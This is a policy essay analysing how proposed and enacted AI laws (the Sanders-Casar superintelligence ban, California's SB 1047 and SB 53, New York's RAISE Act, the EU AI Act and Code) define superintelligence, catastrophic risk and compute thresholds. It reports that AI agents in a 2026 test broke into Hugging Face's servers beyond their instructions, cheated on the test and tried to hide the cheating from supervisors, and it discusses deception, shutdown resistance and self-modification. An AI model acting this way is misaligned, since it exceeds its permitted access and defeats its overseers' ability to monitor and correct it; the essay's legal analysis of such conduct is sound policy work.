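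Ganglani is more persuasive about the "or" in the definition. A system able to destroy or disempower humanity would be illegal even if it were mediocre at everything else. He thinks this could cover a narrow model that designs pathogens. That reading seems too broad, because Stan and the Los Angeles Times describe the clause as requiring the ability to *plan and execute* the disaster. If a model could only propose a genetic sequence, someone would still have to make the virus and spread it. The virus company would therefore have a reasonable defence to the outright ban, at least until someone connected its model to an automated laboratory.

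Removing "undermining" from the clause about government also narrows it. Very few systems, if any, could overthrow a government, but many could help someone undermine one, for instance by writing propaganda or breaking into an agency's computers.

In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI that people can no longer control or turn off. His description is based on control, whereas the bill's main definition is based on ability. A system that outperformed everyone but always obeyed a shutdown command would be legal by Casar's description and illegal under the bill. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were out of their developer's control for a while, but they may not have exceeded humans in most domains. If loss of control is what worries the sponsors most, the ability test addresses it only indirectly.

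Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill forbids acquiring, distributing, developing or deploying a superintelligent system. The ban on acquiring would let the authorities act against someone who downloads a copy and never runs it. The ban on developing creates a harder problem, because a developer often does not know what a model can do until training is well under way. A company could therefore break the law by accident and find out only when it tested the model. Tom's Guide reports that prison terms would depend on recklessness, which gives some protection to people who honestly did not expect the result, but the system itself would still be banned.

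### Precursor characteristics

The bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is the part most likely to affect today's models. The sponsors regard these capabilities as signs of approaching superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that they include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had earlier given resistance to shutdown commands as another example.

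This clause would clearly apply to the virus company because its model helps people design a biological weapon. Nobody would have to prove that the company intended this or that the model could design one alone. None of the European, Texan or British laws would have that effect.

Several existing models may fall under it too. The sponsors claim in their announcement that AI models can create never-before-seen viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. If those claims are correct, some current models already have precursor characteristics. There is also evidence of deception. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

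Each characteristic is a matter of degree, so a drafter would have to set a threshold. "Uplift" means help beyond what someone could manage without the model. A good chemistry textbook gives a beginner some uplift, and so does almost any capable chatbot. SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by excluding information available elsewhere, and a similar exclusion would help here. Deception is harder to define. Any chatbot can bluff in a poker game if a user asks it to, which hardly seems worth prohibiting, while the sponsors fear a model that lies to its developer during a safety test. A usable clause would probably have to cover deception of the people responsible for overseeing a system and exempt games and fiction.

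Ganglani makes the same complaint about self-modification. Developers have long used software that automatically tries different training settings and keeps the best ones, and he calls this a weak form of self-improvement. In the sponsors' announcement, Casar describes the target more narrowly, as AI developing new AI "instead of humans". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* similarly reports that he means models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. But a company could easily avoid a rule limited to work without human input by having one engineer approve each step, even if that engineer understood little of the work.

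It is also unclear what a developer must do when it finds one of these characteristics. Roll Call describes an outright ban on systems that display them. Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. According to both Sanders and Casar's summary and their later announcement, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. These accounts are consistent if a developer has to stop, remove the capability under supervision and then continue. But "removal" could mean erasing the model's knowledge of virology or only training the model to refuse questions about it, and a user with the weights can often undo that training with a little fine-tuning. If only erasure counts, the developer may have no reliable way to comply short of deleting the model.

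### The pause and the approvals after it

The bill would immediately pause the training of new advanced AI systems and the fine-tuning of existing ones, whether or not they are judged dangerous. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary defines advanced AI systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations.

Applying the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D from earlier shows which models this would affect. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

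6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

That is almost four times the limit. A university that downloaded this two-year-old model and fine-tuned it to summarise medical notes would apparently break the pause. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released five months later, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit, so the same university could fine-tune it freely even though it performs about as well as the earlier model. Casar correctly told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the limit would not always separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

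Licensing would replace the pause once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules. Stan reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would first need a charter from the department. "Selling" could cover cloud companies that offer other developers' models. According to Roll Call, a chartered company would submit a plan before it began development and would need final approval before it released the model to the public. The department would monitor systems throughout their life. Tom's Guide adds that the department could order a potentially dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative.

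Officials could therefore question the virus company's plans to train on biological data, examine the model during development, and refuse to let it launch. At each stage the company would have to satisfy the department, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to satisfy a court. Reviewing the plan is probably the most useful stage, because there are no weights to steal yet, but it is also when officials know least, because nobody can test the model yet.

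The department would be a cabinet-level body with a board of scientific advisers. A Senate bill in the previous Congress, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, proposed a smaller body, an office inside the Department of Commerce. A separate department would have more independence and could build up its own expertise, but it would take longer to create, and under the bill proposing it, the whole industry would be waiting for it. Roll Call reports that the new department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

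The Sanders and Casar bill does not allow the department to approve superintelligence. The charter, the plan and the final review apply only to systems below that threshold, so a company whose model crossed it could not apply for approval.

### Arguments over banning a capability

Supporters have a serious reason for refusing any exception. A regulator who approves a drug can estimate from trials how many patients it will harm. Nobody has comparable evidence about a system more capable than its makers, and an error might be impossible to correct. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill on roughly these grounds. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he expects superintelligence to turn out either very well or very badly, and thinks nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, considers an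 existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Such statements from laboratory employees are good evidence that the fear is sincere and fairly well informed, but they provide little evidence about whether this definition would work in court.

The sponsors also argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. Sanders's office points out that Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if a system became too dangerous to operate safely, and that Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. Casar told reporters that letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for making such limits compulsory, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because the companies promised to stop only until they had adequate safeguards. A law that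 made those promises binding would look more like the bill's licensing scheme.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards, would not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He did not say which clause he would change. In an op-ed three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, to end what he sees as a reckless race. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such a deal. Their objection would apply to any unilateral ban, however well it defined superintelligence.

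Ganglani argues that if the definition is too wide, the law forbids ordinary frontier research, and if it is too narrow, the law covers nothing until it is too late. The sponsors seem to have moved from the first error toward the second in September, when they narrowed the permanent ban so that it probably misses current models on the stricter readings. They rely on the precursor clause and the pause to cover the period before superintelligence arrives. This structure is reasonable, but it depends mostly on the precursor clause, which is the vaguest in the bill.

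The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump announced that federal documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Common Dreams judges that he was unaware of the term's established meaning. A statutory definition would override the White House's wording, so the change need not affect the ban in court. But it could confuse officials, who would be enforcing a ban on "artificial superintelligence" while their own guidance used "super intelligence" for all AI, including simple tools such as spam filters.

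### The British bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article, describes the American proposal and a British one, Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Sobel's bill applies to operating a system as well as developing one, so someone who only ran a copy of another person's system would break the law.

An MP can introduce a private member's bill with little more than a title and publish the detailed clauses shortly before its second reading, the first debate on its principle. The argument in September was therefore largely about whether to ban superintelligence, and much less about how to define it. Drafters of a full British statute would face the same choices as in the American one, above all which people's ability to use as the human benchmark and how many domains a system must master.

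The House of Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November 2026. If MPs do not reach a bill by 2:30 p.m. on one of these Fridays, it can proceed only if nobody objects, and government whips usually object to bills that ministers oppose. Downing Street had already rejected a ban, so Sobel's bill had little chance of passing second reading, and it does not appear to have done so.

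### Restricting data centres instead of models

Sanders's earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, avoids these disputes because it never mentions what a model can do. Its purpose in the U.S. Senate draft is to stop new data centre construction "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". From the day of enactment, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre.

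The U.S. Senate bill defines the facilities it covers mostly by engineering criteria. It covers facilities used for AI at scale, as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use advanced liquid or immersion cooling. The facilities can be on one site or on connected sites under common ownership, so a company could not avoid the limit by dividing a campus into smaller buildings. An inspector could check most of these criteria from electrical plans and a site visit. "At scale" is harder to check, and a developer with a 15-megawatt site would have reason to dispute whether it applies.

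This is much easier to enforce than a rule about deception or uplift, but it is only loosely connected to catastrophe. The sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) opens with industry leaders' warnings about catastrophic consequences, including Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and Dario Amodei's prediction that it could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to legislate for federal safety reviews of AI, but also for workers' protections, community approval, utility costs and pollution. A developer that proved its models were harmless could therefore still be unable to build because Congress had not legislated on utility costs.

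The moratorium would also leave existing data centres running, and they are already large enough to train dangerous models. A site of just 20 megawatts, many times smaller than the largest existing ones, could power about 14,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if each needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, the site would perform about 5.6 × 10^18. It would then take about three weeks to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in Sanders's later bill.

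The effect would be greater over several years. Developers could not add capacity in the United States, and since the bill covers upgrades, they probably could not replace old chips with faster ones on a large scale. That would slow the growth of training runs, although researchers would keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computation. The U.S. Senate bill also directs the Commerce Department to block exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, to discourage companies from building elsewhere. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre and could use inspections and subpoenas to check them. Those reports might be more useful than the moratorium, because anyone enforcing a ban on training would first need to know where the chips are.

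The moratorium would hardly affect the virus company, which has already trained its model and could keep selling access from its existing data centres.

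## Defining catastrophic risk in a statute

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have kept a model off the market only if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", so the reach of each ban depended on how it defined that term. A drafter has to decide how large the harm must be, what kinds of events count, how closely the model must be connected to the harm, how likely the harm must be, and what to exclude.

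American legislators have mostly borrowed their definitions from one another. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contained the first, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, adapted it. California then rewrote it as a definition of "catastrophic risk" for SB 53, available in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York adopted the Californian wording in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original act, and Illinois did so in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in 2026. A law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. In all three laws, the definition determines what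 developers must assess, publish and report, but it is not used to ban models.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, then names four dangers that signatories must always assess.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act (original) | SB 53, final RAISE Act, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
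| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties", no number | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | No number |
| Money | $500 million, but not for weapons | $1 billion | More than $1 billion | No sum |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creation or use | Creation or use | Expert-level help with creation or release | Named in the Code |
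| Crime and cyberattack | Attacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight | Crimes without meaningful human intervention | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight | Code names cyberattacks, whoever directs them |
| Evading control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Code names loss of control |
| Anything else | Harms of comparable severity | Nothing | Nothing | Code names harmful manipulation; Act covers rights and society |
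| Causal link | "Caused or materially enabled" | Same, plus a test for human misuse | "Materially contribute" | Risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models |
| Likelihood | "Unreasonable risk", in the ban | "Unreasonable risk", in the ban | "Foreseeable and material risk" | "Reasonably foreseeable" effects |
| Single incident required | No | No | Yes | No |
| Public information excluded | Yes | No | Yes | No |

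### How much harm

All the state texts that set a numerical casualty threshold add deaths and serious injuries together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would pass SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people. SB 1047 referred only to "mass casualties" and did not define the term. A federal statute on violent crime defines a mass killing as three or more deaths, while emergency planners usually use "mass casualty" for an event that overwhelms local hospitals. A developer deciding whether to release a model could not have known which meaning a court would choose.

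The threshold of 50 people is fairly arbitrary. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and legislators halved the number before passing the bill. The difference probably matters little for a ban on release, because a model that could help someone kill 60 people with a virus could probably help them kill 6,000.

The monetary threshold needs more careful definition. SB 53 counts damage to or loss of tangible or intangible property, which would include a wrecked power station and probably stolen cryptocurrency. It is unclear whether lost business counts. California and New York both exclude falls in share value. The original RAISE Act had no such exclusion, and it counted damage to "rights in money or property", which is broader. SB 1047's dollar amounts would have risen each year with inflation, but SB 53's $1 billion threshold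 is fixed. At 3% inflation, it would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years, so the law would gradually cover smaller disasters.

### What kind of event

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both large-scale harm, such as many deaths, and a specified cause. The harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or one of several crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the death toll and these events in one list, which could give the impression that any item is enough by itself.

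The list leaves out ordinary accidents. Suppose an automated air traffic control system built on a frontier model misreads a signal while unsupervised, and 300 people die. Nobody made a weapon, the model did not evade anyone, and a human controller who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault. SB 53 would apparently not cover the crash. The original RAISE Act might have, because it included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence. Under either law, a court would have to decide what a person in the model's place would have intended or known, and there is no settled way to do that for software.

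The choice of events also decides how the law treats an attack that kills 40 people, injures nobody else seriously and destroys $2 billion of property. That treatment depends on who was in charge of the attack. The table below compares three cases: terrorists make a nerve agent with expert help from a model, hackers direct a model as it writes code to wreck a power grid, and an unsupervised AI agent attacks the grid.

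| | Nerve agent | Hackers direct the model | Unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act (original) | Yes, if it passes the human misuse test | No | Yes |
| SB 53, final RAISE Act, SB 315 | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act and Code | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |

Forty deaths is below the thresholds of 50 and 100, so the New York, California and Illinois texts apply only because of the $2 billion loss. If that loss consisted of lost sales and lower share prices, California's SB 53 would cover none of these attacks.

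SB 1047's weapons clause required mass casualties and set no alternative threshold for financial damage, so a court would have had to decide whether 40 deaths were enough. If they were not, the attorney general could have turned to the bill's catch-all for harms of comparable severity. The bill also covered models that gave people "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 has no equivalent, so an attack falls outside its definition if hackers stay in control of the model, even if the damage is the same. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to ban models because criminals could misuse them.

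### How the model must contribute

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act referred to harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". Under SB 53, it is enough that the developer's conduct would "materially contribute" to the harm. Neither phrase has a statutory definition, but contributing is probably easier to prove than enabling. Suppose a trained virologist could have designed a virus alone but saved three months by using a developer's model. The model contributed to the result, but a defence lawyer could reasonably deny that the model enabled it.

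SB 53 applies to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Because storage is included, the risk that someone will steal dangerous weights from a company's poorly protected server and misuse them can count as catastrophic, even if the company has not released the model.

The New York State Senate text of the original RAISE Act had a much stricter rule for harm by "an intervening human actor", such as a terrorist using a chatbot. It required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the actor's conduct be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and that an alternative design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

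This rule could have seriously weakened the ban. If one customer in 50 million is a would-be mass murderer, an attack is foreseeable, but the company would argue that it is not a probable consequence of selling the model. The condition about prevention could also have excused a company whose model was too dangerous to make safe. If the virus company proved that no known safeguard would have stopped the attack, the act, read literally, would not have attributed the harm to the company. A judge might avoid that result by treating the decision not to release a model as a safety measure, but a drafter should say so expressly.

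### How likely the harm must be

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act defined only the harm, and their bans set the required likelihood as an "unreasonable risk" of that harm. SB 53 includes likelihood in the definition by requiring a "foreseeable and material" risk, but it gives no percentage.

Suppose a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that someone will use it to start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is

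0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 a year.

SB 53's threshold of 50 applies to the million people who would die if the pandemic happened, not to the 100 expected deaths. A million is far above the threshold, so the court would then have to decide whether a 1-in-10,000 chance is material.

There is a good argument that a very unlikely catastrophe can still be a "material" risk. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must disclose to investors, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as a benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core, an accident that would normally kill far fewer than a million people. But many people would not call a risk material if it will almost certainly not happen in their lifetimes, and a criminal court would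 tend to give the defendant the benefit of that doubt. The EU's definition has a similar uncertainty, although signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have to assess biological risks anyway.

"Unreasonable" brings in negligence instead, which judges sometimes express as a failure to take a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million. At that value, P × L is 100 × $13 million, or $1.3 billion a year. The developer would have to adopt any effective safeguard that cost less. But if the only effective safeguard were to withhold the model, and withholding it would cost the company and its customers $10 billion a year, the formula would favour release.

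Many people would find that answer unacceptable, since nobody can compensate a million dead. A legislature that agrees with them should not rely on the word "unreasonable" alone. It could set a maximum probability of catastrophe, as safety regulators do in some industries, but no one can yet reliably measure that probability for an AI model.

A statute could also drop the likelihood requirement for the very worst outcomes. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) provide an argument for this in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that international law already obliges states to act, even though scientists disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious and irreversible harm, though they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's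 exact legal limits. Even if they are right about the duty of states, a court could not use the principle to decide what "material" means in a particular statute, so their argument is more useful to legislators drafting one.

### Single incidents, gradual harm and loss of power

A model that caused 100 separate accidents a year, each killing one person, would have the same number of expected deaths as the model with the small chance of a pandemic, and those deaths would be far more certain. SB 53 would not cover this second model, because the deaths or damage must arise from "a single incident".

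The phrase "a single incident" excludes ordinary product-safety failures, such as bad medical advice or self-driving car crashes, which other laws already cover. But it also lets defendants dispute what counts as one incident. If AI agents defraud a million people of $2,000 each, the total loss is $2 billion, but a defence lawyer would count a million incidents. SB 1047 partly avoided this problem with the words "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". A drafter could write "a single incident or a connected series of incidents".

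The state definitions mostly omit political harm. A government could use a model to watch every citizen or rig an election without killing 50 people or destroying any property. The EU's definition is broad enough to cover these uses because it includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole.

Officials could abuse a broad definition, which is one reason to leave politics out of it. A commenter on *Guide to SB 1047*, a LessWrong post, imagined Governor Newsom asking the attorney general to shut down Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, over its political posts. The attorney general would have to explain that the bill dealt with weapons, mass casualties and $500 million of damage. This argument is sound for SB 53, which has a closed list, but weaker for SB 1047, which had a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" that the commenter overlooked. A court would probably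 have read that clause narrowly, but an ambitious attorney general could have tried to use it.

Some federal proposals set no numerical thresholds. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act refers to systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have officials study "existential threats to humanity". This wording covers a danger that SB 53 could miss. If AI systems gradually took over banking, government administration and military supply until nobody could switch them off, but nobody died and no property was lost, SB 53 would not apply, even though the systems had evaded human control.

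Nobody could say when disempowerment had occurred. People who let software make their decisions may be losing power, or they may just be saving time. A judge can count deaths or add up repair bills, but has no comparable way to measure humanity's control over its future. A numerical definition has less of an advantage in a ban, though, because a ban is supposed to work before the disaster, when there is nothing to count. The court would have to rely on predictions under either kind of definition.

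### Information that is already public

California, New York and Illinois exclude risks posed by information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, their term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. The virus company would try to claim this exclusion by showing that every fact its model gave had already been published in a journal. It would probably fail if the model had assembled those facts from 200 papers into one laboratory procedure and then corrected the user's mistakes, because no public source offers the information in a similar form. The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not help a company whose agent broke into a network, even if the agent used publicly documented hacking techniques.

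California's earlier bill, SB 1047, used a test based on what "an ordinary person" could reasonably find. This would have helped prosecutors when the only sources were highly technical, but a developer could have pointed to a smaller model, below the bill's compute threshold, that gave the same answer. SB 53 rules out that defense by disregarding all information from foundation models. It may have created another, since a user can post a chatbot's answer on a website, and a developer could then argue that the website is a public source.

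The newer laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". States have little choice, because they generally cannot regulate federal operations. If Congress copied this exclusion into a national ban, it would be choosing to let the armed forces build systems that companies could not.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early practical test of SB 53. According to KQED, OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped them without OpenAI's help.

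The break-in is the kind of event SB 53 covers, because the models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, although OpenAI could reply that its staff had set up the exercise. But it did not reach the law's threshold for harm, since nobody died and there is no sign of property damage near $1 billion. For the same reason, it was not a critical harm under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act.

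SB 53's reporting duty covers "critical safety incidents", which the statute defines separately in four categories: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, death or injury from loss of control, and certain kinds of deception. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that the first three, which require actual harm, do not apply.

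It is doubtful whether the break-in counts as deception under the statute. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents' reported attempts to hide their cheating are evidence of deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, arguably not deception or escape. But the state would need to connect the episode with an increased risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. LawAI thinks it possible that the break-in meets some of these requirements, but far less clear that it meets all of them.

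At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His statement is good evidence of how California applies the law, but it is not a court ruling, and he made it before outside investigators published their detailed findings later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, none of which triggered the law either. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

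Legislators could have avoided this result. According to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incidents to those that cause harm. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had covered incidents in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, or in which technical controls critically failed. The New York bill required such an incident to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but did not require that anyone be hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours under the original RAISE Act.

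The EU's Code would probably have covered it too. Signatories promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, though OpenAI might have disputed whether the promise applied to unreleased models.

The models could still have posed a catastrophic risk despite California's conclusion, because the incident categories mostly cover harm that has already happened, while the definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that might happen. A prosecutor enforcing a ban could use the break-in as evidence that the same agents might attack a hospital network or a power company. The prosecutor would then have to show that such an attack could plausibly cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

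### Using a reporting definition for a ban

A legislature could write a ban in one sentence by forbidding developers to deploy any frontier model that poses a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it. Large developers already assess their models against that definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the rules in the three states a de facto national standard. The definition's wording also derives from a ban in an earlier bill, SB 1047. In their analysis of that bill, California State Assembly staff wrote that prohibiting models only in extreme cases, where they pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage, was part of the "bare minimum" the public should expect.

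An overly broad definition does much more harm in a ban, where it keeps a useful model off the market, than in a reporting rule, where it makes a company write an unnecessary document. SB 53's definition covers any foreseeable and material risk, regardless of the model's benefits or the developer's efforts to reduce the danger. In a ban with this definition, good safeguards would help only if they made the remaining risk immaterial. A developer facing prison would also argue that "material" is too vague to give fair warning.

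Reporting laws also leave much of the judgement to the companies. Under SB 53, each large developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, then publishes and follows them, so two companies can choose quite different thresholds and both comply. A court enforcing a ban would need one threshold that applied to every developer.

A ban could also make the reports less useful. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. If an honest statement that a risk was material could be used as evidence of an illegal release, company lawyers would stop anyone from writing one. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a cautious lawyer could often avoid calling a risk material without breaking the law.

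Illinois's legislators do not seem to have had a ban in mind. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said at the signing that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards and "not by banning the technology", according to the Daily Herald. The United States did ban civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, but his remark suggests that lawmakers who accepted this definition for reports might not accept it for a ban.

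The original RAISE Act had a better solution, which was to use one definition of critical harm for both purposes with a different test of likelihood for each. A developer had to report an incident that provided evidence of an increased risk, and could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk. A drafter could do the same with SB 53's numbers and list of events, preferably adding cyberattacks that people direct. The reporting duty would then cover near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in, while the ban would cover only models whose remaining danger was too great to justify their release.

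## Setting a line that can be tested: compute, capabilities and warning signs

A developer has to judge whether a model would pose an unreasonable risk before spending $100 million on a training run, when there is no model to examine, whereas a court can decide years later. Drafters have therefore looked for measurable proxies for danger: the amount of computation used in training, a model's test results, or warning signs such as an ability to improve itself. A developer can calculate the computation in advance, but it is the proxy least closely related to danger.

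### Counting the computation

The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D contains a 6 because, for each token, the software performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A developer can also count from the hardware, by multiplying the chips' total running time by the operations each performs per second. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. If each chip managed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total was

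30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25.

The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 for the same model. A gap of that size matters only for a model close to the line, and a statute can remove it by specifying which method to use.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. A developer runs many experiments before the main run, abandons some runs halfway, and may use another model to write part of the training data. California's SB 53 counts the original run plus later fine-tuning and other material changes. The recitals of the EU's AI Act also count the generation of synthetic data. Distillation, or training a small model to imitate a large one's answers, creates a bigger gap because the small model's own run can use very little compute. The original RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

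Policymakers did not choose 10^25 or 10^26 operations as the point where danger begins. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, when outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 and very few other models above the threshold. Two months earlier, an executive order by President Biden had required developers to report training runs above 10^26, more than any known model had used, so that the duty would apply to the next generation. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 1047 had already used 10^26, and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act adopted the same figure later that year.

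By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25, so the European line no longer covers only a handful of products. Epoch estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is several times above 10^26. Most developers no longer publish the figures, so a complete list for late 2026 would be guesswork. Amazon's Ergo probably falls between the two lines. It would have needed about 300 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26, roughly eight times what Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

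### What the count leaves out

Training after the original run can greatly improve a model's capabilities while adding little to its total training compute. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), compared techniques such as fine-tuning and giving a model access to tools. Most of them improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original run. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could therefore perform like one trained with well over 10^25, while its own total stayed well below the line.

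Computation at the time of use doesn't count at all. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a particular server on one attempt. A user who runs it 100 times, with each attempt independent of the others, has a chance of

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

of getting in at least once. The weights are the same, and so is the training total. This works best where success is obvious, as it is in hacking. It works much less well for designing a virus, because somebody has to test each design in a laboratory.

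### How the line erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. If a capability needs C₀ operations today and efficiency improves g-fold each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t.

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^25 operations today. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, and it leaves out improvements in the chips.

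| | Operations needed | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^25 | $14 million |
| After three years, 3-fold yearly gain | 3.7 × 10^23 | $510,000 |
| After three years, 6-fold yearly gain | 4.6 × 10^22 | $64,000 |

A ban with a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute would by then miss some models with the capability it was written to stop, while still covering large models that may be harmless.

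It is uncertain how quickly better algorithms will erode a compute threshold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) used results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls roughly 2.8-fold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, which corresponds to an annual fall of between about 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Compounded over three years, the reductions at the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 25.

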